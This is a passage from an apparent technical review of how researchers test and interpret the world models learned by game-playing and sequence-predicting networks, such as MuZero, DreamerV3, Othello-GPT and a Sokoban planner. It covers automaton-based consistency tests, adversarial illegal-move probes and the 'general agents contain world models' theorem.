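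The path channels don't represent the penalty for each step. The agent still usually takes short routes, because a short path generally connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues separated a path's length from how soon it connects by partly filling in two routes, leaving two squares to fill in on each. The network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. It may account for the penalty elsewhere, perhaps by counting planned moves when it computes the value.

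The DRC also never has to produce the next board. After each move it receives a new observation, which removes the completed move from the plan. Its knowledge of transitions is therefore a set of local relations between planned moves. MuZero's dynamics function gets no such observation, so its latent state must contain enough information to make the next prediction.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

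DreamerV3, unlike the DRC, has an explicit world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the model predicts the next latent state from the previous one and the action, while other networks reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent learns its policy from sequences that the model generates.

Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, searched a DreamerV3 agent for circuits, small sets of weights that are enough for a particular behaviour. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the agent's parameters could store and use memories well enough to keep its full performance. They emerged early in training, and keeping only those weights could improve an agent that had not finished learning. Edits to the circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

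The circuits differ from the Sokoban account in that they identify which weights the agent needs without stating a rule that those weights implement. A circuit chosen because it preserves performance may also leave out rules that the task doesn't require. DreamerV3 uses imagined sequences to train its policy rather than to choose moves during play, so damage to the part that predicts ahead might not immediately affect the score.

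### What would change with MuZero

In some respects, MuZero's dynamics function should be easier to analyse than the DRC. Researchers know where MuZero computes transitions, whereas the DRC uses the same kernels to move boxes, spread value along paths and discard bad routes. Ordinary search code chains MuZero's moves together, so the dynamics function only has to predict the result of one move at a time. It also computes each action's result separately, so a researcher can apply two actions to the same latent state and trace where the results begin to differ. In Go, the first weights applied to the action plane show how the move enters the calculation.

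Size is the most obvious obstacle. The Sokoban network has 1.28 million parameters, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues. The dynamics function in MuZero's board-game network has 16 residual blocks, each nearly as large as the whole Sokoban network. Each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions between sets of 256 planes, and each convolution has 589,824 weights.

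Depth also makes the analysis harder. The DRC reuses the same three layers at every tick, so a channel keeps its meaning and researchers can follow it over time. MuZero reuses its dynamics function as a whole, but each block inside it has its own weights, so a plane's meaning may change from one block to the next. Residual connections help a little because each block adds its output to its input. Unchanged parts of the board can therefore pass straight through, and researchers can look at what each block adds. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a residual network that plays Sokoban. However, Taufeeque and colleagues explained only the DRC and warned that other designs may learn different algorithms.

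Whether a single kernel can show a rule also depends on the game. A push in Sokoban involves only a few neighbouring squares, which fit within a 3 × 3 kernel. A capture in Go depends on whether any stone in a connected group touches an empty point, and the group may stretch across the board. A network could need many convolutions to compute this, so no single kernel would show the rule.

A MuZero agent for Sokoban would be easier to start with than one for Go, and Hamrick and colleagues have already trained such agents. Researchers could search the dynamics function for the one-square shift that appears in the DRC's kernels, then check whether the shift depends on the square beyond the box being free. No published study appears to have tried this.

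## Testing networks against the known rules of a game

Examining weights is slow and has worked only on small networks. When researchers already know the rules of a game, they can instead treat the network as a black box and check whether its outputs fit those rules. They have to check more than whether the next move is legal, because a network can nearly always produce legal moves and still model the game incorrectly.

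### A game as a state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states, one of which is the start, and a table that gives the next state for every state and input. Noughts and crosses is such a machine, with the positions as its states and the nine cells as its inputs. The cells are numbered here 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom.

Someone who saw only lists of moves, and never a board, could still work out the states, because two lists lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. For example, if X moves first, the openings 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 both put X in the two top corners and O between them, so the same continuations are legal after both.

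The opening 1-3-2 fills the same three cells as 1-2-3 but swaps the marks in cells 2 and 3. The legal next moves are the same after both openings, since cells 4 to 9 are free. The shortest continuations that are legal after one opening but not the other have four moves, for example 5-4-8-6. The last move, to 6, is illegal after 1-2-3 because O's moves to 5 and 8 complete the middle column and end the game, but it is legal after 1-3-2 because O has no line.

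The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalizes this idea. It groups together all move sequences that allow the same legal continuations. If there are finitely many groups, a machine with one state per group follows the rules exactly, and no smaller machine does. The states depend only on which sequences are legal, not on how a network encodes a position. However, legality alone leaves out the scoring rules. No move is legal after a win or a draw, so the machine would merge the two unless each sequence also recorded the result.

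### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector after each one, much as MuZero's dynamics function updates the latent state after each move. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of symbols, then recovered state machines from the trained networks.

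They used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which builds a machine from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a sequence is valid, which only requires running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a whole machine matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a sequence as a counterexample.

Nobody can compare the network and the machine from L\* on every sequence, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the second answer. They divided the network's possible vectors into regions, treated each region as a state, and explored this rough machine alongside the one from L\*. When the two machines gave different results for a sequence, the program checked the network's result. If the machine from L\* was wrong, the sequence became a counterexample for L\*. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse, and the program split one of them.

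On seven standard test languages, whose machines have at most five states, the method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds each. It also found false rules in networks that appeared to make no errors. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

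L\* found no good machine for the email network within the time limit of 400 seconds. After about three minutes, it had proposed one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training examples. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 reachable positions, and Go has vastly more, so extracting a complete machine from MuZero is not a realistic goal. Searching for counterexamples is more realistic, because one legal sequence that the network handles wrongly is enough to prove an error.

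### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the theorem into two tests that don't require extracting a machine. They applied them mainly to transformers that predict the next symbol in a sequence. These networks give every symbol some probability, so they counted a symbol as accepted if its probability was above a threshold of 1%.

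The compression test starts from two sequences that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after the first sequence and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second. A single rejection counts as a failure.

The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and uses the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other, such as 5-4-8-6 in the example above. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after the one sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the network treats this way that are in fact legal after the one sequence but not the other. A network that accepted everything would always pass the compression test but have zero recall.

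Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to illustrate the need for long continuations. The grid is 1,000 rows high, and play continues until it is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that always gives each of the seven columns the same probability ignores the board, yet it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, converted into lists of compass directions. The true rules are a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks were trained on the shortest routes between pickup and drop-off points, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random walks.

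| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. It had learned the city by the usual measures, but it rarely treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent.

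Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their drawing method added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real map. The map still had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they corrupted correct routes at random, at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's false streets.

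The faults mattered when a driver had to leave the planned route. Replacing 1% of turns with another legal turn cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its routes when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

In Othello, two networks from the original Othello-GPT study scored very differently on the tests. The one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for recall. When 10% of moves were replaced by other legal ones, about 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other network.

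The championship network's much smaller training set may partly explain both this gap and the probe results on the same two networks.

### What a failed compression test means

A network can get a low compression score without confusing the two starting points. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 20 turns. To pass a test, the network must accept all 600 turns. If it gets each turn right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass only about 55% of the tests.

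In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), compression on the taxi task fell from 0.983 to 0.167 as the destination moved farther away, although the two routes to the shared intersection stayed the same. A decoder still identified the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of conditions. Illegal moves became more common as compression fell (r = −0.957). The network apparently encoded its position correctly at the start but not later, which is also a common problem when unrolling MuZero's dynamics function.

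Changes to training can raise the compression score. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.71, the highest of four training methods, for a network that also learns to predict its own next latent state. This training objective resembles the consistency loss in EfficientZero. Training on several future symbols at once also improved compression in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). MuZero might benefit similarly from training on five future steps, but its targets are policies, values and rewards instead of moves.

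### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold in these tests is arbitrary. They instead use an adversary that always plays legal moves and tries to make the network reply with an illegal one. At each turn, it picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. This method needs no threshold, and it also works for games that no finite machine can describe.

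The tests covered 24 chess networks. Those with the largest training sets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, but the adversary found errors in every network. One network, trained on 10 million random games to predict the next symbol, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the adversary.

A network trained on 16 million human games had a much lower failure rate, just under 40%, when Balogh and Jelasity started the test games from openings in its training data. The rate rose to 86% when they started from positions reached by 30 random legal moves from each player. Training on good play had kept the network to familiar lines of play but had not taught it the general rules.

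Balogh and Jelasity also used an adversary that picked moves to confuse a linear board probe. When this made the network trained on human games play an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about 81% of the time. In those cases, the probe had decoded enough of the board to rule the move out, but the network played it anyway. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the decoded board changed the predicted moves as the rules require.

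### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict the next state correctly without computing it in the way that people would call the rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The simulator used Newton's law of gravitation:

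$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between a planet and its sun, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant.

To find out whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, to predict the force on a planet, with 1% of the true forces as examples. The predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the forces it predicted. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search could find it.

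In the same study, Vafa and colleagues ran a fine-tuning version of the compression test on Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and checked whether two games that reached the same board got the same prediction. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71.

This result is compatible with the near-perfect compression of the network trained on random Othello games in 2024, because the two tests measure different things. The earlier test concerned the task the network had trained on, while fine-tuning measures how readily a network reuses what it has learned for a new task. A network may track the board well enough to choose legal moves without organising its predictions around the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, it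 often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network had failed because of its design. They identified three assumptions that it lacked:

- Nearby positions should look alike to the network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates from those codes only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.86). Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates.
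- Small errors should not grow out of control. They added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to correct for it.
- The next position should depend only on the recent past. They varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

The last change determined what the network computed. When the network received only the two latest positions, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from it almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). When it received 100 positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could read the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The network given 100 positions had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, and its predictions were more accurate.

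So with a suitable design, a network can learn to represent the force in Newton's law, but Liu and colleagues relied on already knowing the law, which weakens the result. They chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need exactly two, which builds part of the answer into the design. They also had to know to probe for force. A further weakness is that the network didn't produce an equation, and they acknowledge that turning its activations into a law requires a separate step, such as symbolic regression.

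Both networks predicted orbits well, so accurate prediction alone didn't determine which description they learned. MuZero's dynamics function receives only one latent state and one action, a limit similar to the short window. But the representation function can encode many earlier frames in that latent state, so the limit doesn't force the model to use a local rule.

### How often a model must see each rule

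All these tests measure a network's knowledge of a game as a whole. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured that knowledge one rule at a time. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, in which players must discover the rules for themselves.

The researchers define a mechanic as a condition together with the change it causes, such as a tile that rotates any object placed on it. They modified the programs of 20 games to log when each of 69 mechanics took effect and which cells it changed. They then ran a world model on recordings of human play, and it predicted each frame before learning from it. Its score for each mechanic was the share of the cells changed by that mechanic that it predicted correctly. A score for the whole frame would have been uninformative, because copying the previous frame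 gets 98.8% of cells right.

Onoda and colleagues built a world model called WARC, a transformer pretrained on other games that kept updating its weights after every move. They counted a mechanic as learned once the model's average accuracy on it over all exposures so far reached 70% and stayed there. WARC learned only about a fifth of the mechanics within ten exposures, half within 36, and 62% within 100. It never learned 31.4% of them. DreamerV3, with the same number of updates per move, never learned 98.6%.

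WARC found some situations much harder than others. The table gives its average accuracy over the first 100 repeat exposures, according to what was new about each one:

| Action | Seen before | New place | New direction or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object with a key | 96.2% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Clicking on an object | 72.9% | 52.8% | 34.3% |

A model that had learned "this key moves the piece one step" as a general rule would lose less accuracy in a new direction. WARC was also slow to learn when a rule does not apply. The first time a wall or another object blocked a move, it often predicted that the moving object would pass through. It predicted no change for only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for a version that had not learned from the game. After five or more blocked moves, it did at least as well as that version.

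In a further experiment, Onoda and colleagues removed every example of one mechanic from WARC's updates but let it learn from the rest of the game. Its accuracy on that mechanic stayed close to that of the version without updates, so it apparently could not learn the mechanic from examples of other rules.

This is a problem for rules that rarely come up. The study leaves out the rarest, the ending rule, because reaching the goal happens only once per level, which is too seldom to measure. The criterion also covers only situations that came up in human play.

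Researchers could apply the same method to MuZero by labelling every move in its Go training games as a plain placement, a capture or a ko capture, and tracking the error for each kind as the number of examples grew. Those games contain no illegal moves, so they wouldn't train a dynamics function that learned as WARC does to predict that a stone can't go on an occupied point.

### Two move orders in MuZero

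The compression test needs some changes for MuZero, which does not output a list of legal moves. Its policy gives low probabilities to illegal moves and bad moves alike, so a threshold would mix them up. A researcher could compare the complete outputs instead:

1. Choose a real position and two orders of the same moves, usually by swapping two moves by the same player. Use the real rules to confirm that every move is legal and that both orders lead to the same state.
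2. Run the representation function once on the starting position, then unroll the dynamics function along each order.
3. Compare the policies and values that the prediction function gives for the two final latent states.
4. Unroll both along the same further moves $c$, including some the agent rarely plays, and compare the outputs after each one.

The difference between the policies could be

$$D(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \left|\,p_A(m \mid c) - p_B(m \mid c)\,\right|$$

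where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the move probabilities after the two orders. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they share no moves. The researcher would need the same figure for pairs of different positions to know what counts as small.

Pairs of different positions can also be used for the distinction test. Suppose two games of noughts and crosses open 1-2-3 and 1-3-2, and O then takes the centre in both. X has to block at cell 8 in the first game and at cell 7 in the second. A model that had mixed up the marks in cells 2 and 3 would get at least one of these blocks wrong, even if its policy had looked sensible before O's move.

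Comparing outputs avoids the problem that two different latent states can stand for the same board. Comparing activations can still be informative if they match. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measured compression as the overlap between the neurons that two prompts activated, and found nearly complete overlap when both prompts led to the same state. A poor match in MuZero would be harder to interpret, because the two latent states could still stand for the same board.

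Comparing the model's predictions for two move orders that reach the same position wouldn't require a decoder, a probe or changes to the network. But it would check the model's consistency more than its accuracy. A Go model that never removed captured stones could treat both move orders alike and pass. The researcher should therefore also run the representation function on the real final position and compare the resulting policy and value with the unrolled ones. Guei and colleagues made that comparison along the moves of recorded games, but not for two orders of the same moves. Neither comparison would detect an error that never affects the policy, value or reward.

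The chess adversary could expose errors that don't show up in ordinary play. It would choose legal moves that lead MuZero's unrolled policy to favour an illegal one, with the masking of illegal moves switched off.

None of these studies tested MuZero. Vafa and colleagues used maps, games, logic puzzles and orbits. DreamerV3 is the model most similar to MuZero in the exposure study. Another group may have run a state-machine test on MuZero, but these studies don't describe one.

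### When the board is not the whole state

Two move orders can produce the same board but different states. In Go, if Black has just captured a stone in a ko, White may not recapture at once. If Black had made the capture earlier, and the players had then exchanged moves elsewhere, the same stones could be on the board but White would be free to recapture. A researcher who compared only the boards would expect identical policies and mark a correct model as wrong.

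Some Go rulesets forbid a return to any earlier board. Under those rules, the state includes every board since the start of the game, so different move orders almost never lead to the same state. The difference seldom matters, however.

Chess has the same complication. The openings 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 put the pieces on the same squares. But the first ends with a knight move and the second with a pawn move, so the count towards a draw under the fifty-move rule is different. They also pass through different positions, which matters for draws by repetition.

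These cases also allow a more precise test, which compares two Go positions that differ only in whether the ko rule bans a recapture. The recapture would have to be clearly the best move when it is legal. A correct model should give it a low probability when it is banned and might favour it when it is legal. If the policies for the two positions are the same, the latent state has probably lost the information about the ban, or the prediction function doesn't use it.

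Gomoku would be an easier game to start with, because its legal moves depend only on the stones and whose turn it is. Guei and colleagues' Gomoku networks receive no earlier positions as input, so their representation function gives a board the same latent state however the game reached it. If the unrolled predictions differ between two move orders that reach the same board, the difference would have to come from the dynamics function.

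## Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices

Checking a network against known rules can expose errors, but an agent's choices can reveal more than that. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, a researcher can work out from its choices alone how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The researcher needs no access to the weights or activations. (Later papers often cite the work by its title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models*.)

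### The agent and its goals

The environment in the proof has finitely many states and at least two actions. Action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. There are no rewards, and the agent always sees the true state. Every state must be reachable from every other.

The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and responds with an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the sequence. "Eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has a depth of 2. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

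For every goal up to depth $n$, an agent with failure rate $\delta$ must have at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance of success. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ must succeed at least 30% of the time.

Theorem 1 states that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

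$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for $n > 1$ and a deterministic agent, one that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

### A bet on one transition

Suppose a door has a faulty lock, and a researcher wants to know how often a push opens it. The method is to offer the agent a bet:

1. Fix a number of attempts $N$. After each push, the agent has to return to the closed door before it pushes again.
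2. Pick a threshold $k$ and give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can start with action $a$, and the door must then open at most $k$ times in $N$ attempts. Or it can start with a different action $b$, and the door must open more than $k$ times. Nothing the agent does can satisfy both.
3. Look at the agent's first action, which commits it to one alternative.
4. Start from $k=0$ and raise the threshold until the agent switches from $b$ to $a$. If this happens at $k^*$, the estimate is $k^*/N$.

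The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, and an optimal agent switches at the median of that distribution. If the door opens 70% of the time and $N=10$, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" up to $k=6$ and switches at $k=7$. The estimate is then $7/10 = 0.7$.

The researcher needs to see only the agent's first action and doesn't have to watch any of the attempts. But each set of bets recovers only one probability. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions and nine moves, so there are about 270 million combinations of position, move and next position, each with its own probability.

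### How accurate the estimate is

Each attempt takes two subgoals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the outcome. With the first action added, $N$ attempts make a goal of depth $2N+1$, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. For a door that opens half the time, the largest possible errors at this depth are

$$\delta = 0:\ \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50 \times 1}} = 0.1 \qquad\qquad \delta = 0.5:\ \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.14$$

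The bound overstates the error in this example. An optimal agent would switch at 12 or 13, giving an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ may pick the worse alternative only if that alternative's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It must therefore switch between 11 and 14, so the estimate is between 0.44 and 0.56.

Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. With $\delta = 0.9$, the bound for the same door falls to 0.1 at a depth of 501. If an outcome is certain or impossible, the bound is zero for any $\delta$ below 1, because the agent must avoid an alternative that can never succeed. A single attempt is then enough. In principle this suits board games, where the rules fix the result of every move.

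### Immediate goals and unlikely outcomes

Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can't be used to bound any single transition probability, even if the agent is perfect at all its goals. Each goal of such an agent is to be in one of a given set of states at the next step.

The reason is that the agent only has to know which action is most likely to hit the target. Suppose either of two levers might open the door. If the agent pulls the left one, this shows only that the left lever is at least as likely to work as the right. Both might work every time, or neither might ever work. The longer bets avoid this problem because they compare a transition's successes with its own failures, instead of comparing two actions whose probabilities are both unknown.

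The method can also miss unlikely outcomes, which the agent may never have to learn. If a push breaks the lock 1% of the time, there is a 78% chance that 25 pushes won't break it at all. The best bet is then always "at most zero", and the estimate is 0. An agent whose model had an unbreakable lock would make the same choices and do equally well. Even an optimal agent would have to face at least 69 attempts, a depth of 139, before its bets differed from that agent's.

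"Unlikely" here describes the outcome of taking a particular action in a particular state. A capture in Go may be uncommon, but it is certain once a player places the right stone. The theorem also covers positions that rarely arise, but only because it assumes that the agent can reach them when asked to and do well there.

### Agents that break the assumptions

To test the method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, then used it to plan for whatever goal they received. The recovery algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. It used simpler bets than the proof does, such as "$N$ successes in a row" against "$k$ failures in a row". The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

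| Goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth and every amount of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about them. The method still worked well for agents with a low average failure rate, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

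Deeper goals stopped helping beyond a certain point, probably because the agents' own models were imperfect. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. With 100 tries, an estimate of a 0.2 probability is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remained, so the deepest bets apparently recovered the agents' models almost exactly, including their mistakes.

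This test is easy in one respect, because the agents had explicit models and planned with them correctly, so their choices were bound to reflect a model. The experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a model-free agent or on one whose planner is unreliable.

### Weaker assumptions and tighter limits

Several papers from 2026 change the theorem's assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average, which fits the experiments better, and allows agents that choose at random. The resulting error bound has a term that deeper goals don't remove. With one choice of constants, an average failure rate of 0.04 adds 0.06 to the bound at any depth. This makes sense because an agent with a good average can still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

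*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that choose randomly, provided that $\delta$ is below 0.5. Above that, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes proved that bets between just two sequences of subgoals are enough to recover these probabilities, with an error that shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$.

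The two papers seem to disagree about environments where the agent can't see the whole state. Cifuentes extends the theorem to these environments, while Nayebi argues that the transition probabilities can't generally be recovered, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same behaviour. The results differ because the papers use different kinds of goals. Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

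A more basic objection is that few agents are competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if an imperfect deterministic agent chooses actions using only its current state and goal, then for any $\delta$ below 1, its failure rate exceeds $\delta$ on some sufficiently deep goal. For these agents, the argument that depth compensates for frequent failure eventually stops holding.

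Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. When an agent passes their test, the error bound is much tighter. In their example with a depth of 100, it is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. But the test needs the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can't be used to discover unknown rules, though it could still be used to check a network that plays a game whose rules are known.

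*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) likewise limits the guarantee to actions that an agent can reliably use. A robot that can pick up any uncovered block must have an accurate model of doing so, but it may know nothing about what happens if it tries to lift a covered one. This is a more plausible description of a strong game-playing agent, which may accurately model the moves it considers but have false rules for the others.

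### The environment's dynamics and the agent's own model

Theorem 1 concerns the true dynamics of the environment. Because the agent succeeds in the real environment, its choices have to agree with the real probabilities. The model that the agent itself uses is a different thing and may be wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same bets can recover this model too, if one assumption changes. The agent no longer has to do well in reality, only by the standards of its own model $\mathcal{M}$:

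$$P_{\mathcal M}(\text{success}\mid\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P_{\mathcal M}(\text{success}\mid\pi')$$

The algorithm and the error bound stay as they were, but the result is now an estimate of $\mathcal{M}$.

Suppose an agent in the corridor plans with the false model in which the lamp never changes colour, and a researcher offers it bets on how often the lamp will switch. The agent will always bet on "at most zero", so the researcher will estimate the switching probability as 0. The agent is incompetent by the original assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply, but under the revised assumption the researcher has correctly recovered the false rule in the agent's model.

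The agent makes the same choices in both cases, so its choices can't show which assumption holds. In a related result, Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A researcher who wrongly assumes the agent is competent could therefore mistake its errors for the rules of the game.

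The bets also don't show that the agent contains a separate model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier theorem on causal models. The method can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly, because its bets may then be wrong. A probe of the agent's activations might still find the model.

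### Why MuZero doesn't fit the theorem

Richens and colleagues mention MuZero only as an example of an agent with an explicit model. The first obstacle to applying the theorem is that MuZero learns a single objective and takes no goal as input, so we can't have a Go network choose between goals that depend on what happens to a particular stone.

An optimal policy for a single objective reveals much less about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated that if all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, the policy provides exactly $|\mathcal S|\log_2|\mathcal A|$ bits, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The corridor has six combinations of cell and colour and two actions, so for an environment of this size the policy provides six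 bits, one for the better action in each combination. A full description would need 60 independent probabilities, and we can't tell whether the lamp switches from knowing that "always advance" is optimal.

A researcher could use MuZero's frozen dynamics function to build a new agent that accepts goals, much as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did with TD-MPC2. The bets would then test the dynamics function, the new planner and the probe that recognises goal states all at once. The agent might also be too weak for the theorem, because search with MuZero's learned model and a uniform prior often failed.

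Reachability is another problem. The bets require the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, but in noughts and crosses and Gomoku the marks stay on the board, so no position can recur within a game. Counting the start of a new game as a transition would fix this in theory, but MuZero's model has no such transition because its training treats the end of a game as a state that no action leaves.

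The theorem also does not account for an opponent. A researcher could treat the opponent as part of the environment, but only if its move probabilities stayed fixed, and in self-play the opponent changes during training. Even with a fixed opponent, the recovered probabilities would mix the rules with the opponent's habits. If X takes the centre and O replies in a corner 80% of the time, the 0.8 describes O's play, not the rules of noughts and crosses.

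A researcher can study MuZero's learned transitions more directly than through bets by running its dynamics function on any sequence of actions, including moves the agent would never choose. This requires no assumption about how competent the agent is. The output is a latent state, so the researcher still has to decode it, probe it or compare the predictions that follow from it.

Running the dynamics function directly also isolates its errors from the rest of the agent. If MuZero's policy prior and value predictions compensated for poor dynamics, as their counterparts seem to in TD-MPC2, the bets could recover a more accurate model than the dynamics function contains. Bets are more useful for agents that have no dynamics function to run, such as the Sokoban network, provided those agents can be given goals.

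## Models written as explicit rules

The methods described so far try to work out the rules that an opaque network has learned. The alternative is to build a learner that writes its model as equations or code, which people can read without a probe or a decoder. The rules it writes may still be wrong.

### Equations for a learned latent state

Symbolic regression is easiest when somebody has already chosen the right variables, such as a planet's position and velocity. If the input is only images or other indirect measurements, the method has to find the variables as well. *Distilling Governing Laws and Source Input for Dynamical Systems from Videos* (2022) describes an early method that recovered the equations of simple moving objects, with the correct coefficients, from video.

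Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, learn the variables and the dynamics together. Their encoder $h$ turns a few successive observations $X_n$ into a latent state. A dynamics model $F$ predicts how fast the latent state is changing, and the method unrolls it in small time steps $\Delta t$:

$$\hat z_{n,0} = h(X_n) \qquad\quad \hat z_{n,j+1} = \hat z_{n,j} + \Delta t\,F(\hat z_{n,j}, a_{n+j})$$

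Training uses a consistency loss between the unrolled and encoded states, with an extra term to prevent collapse. The method uses no rewards, values or decoder.

$F$ can be an ordinary neural network. To get equations, Schmidt and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum of simple terms, a technique called SINDy:

$$\dot z = \Xi\,\theta(z)$$

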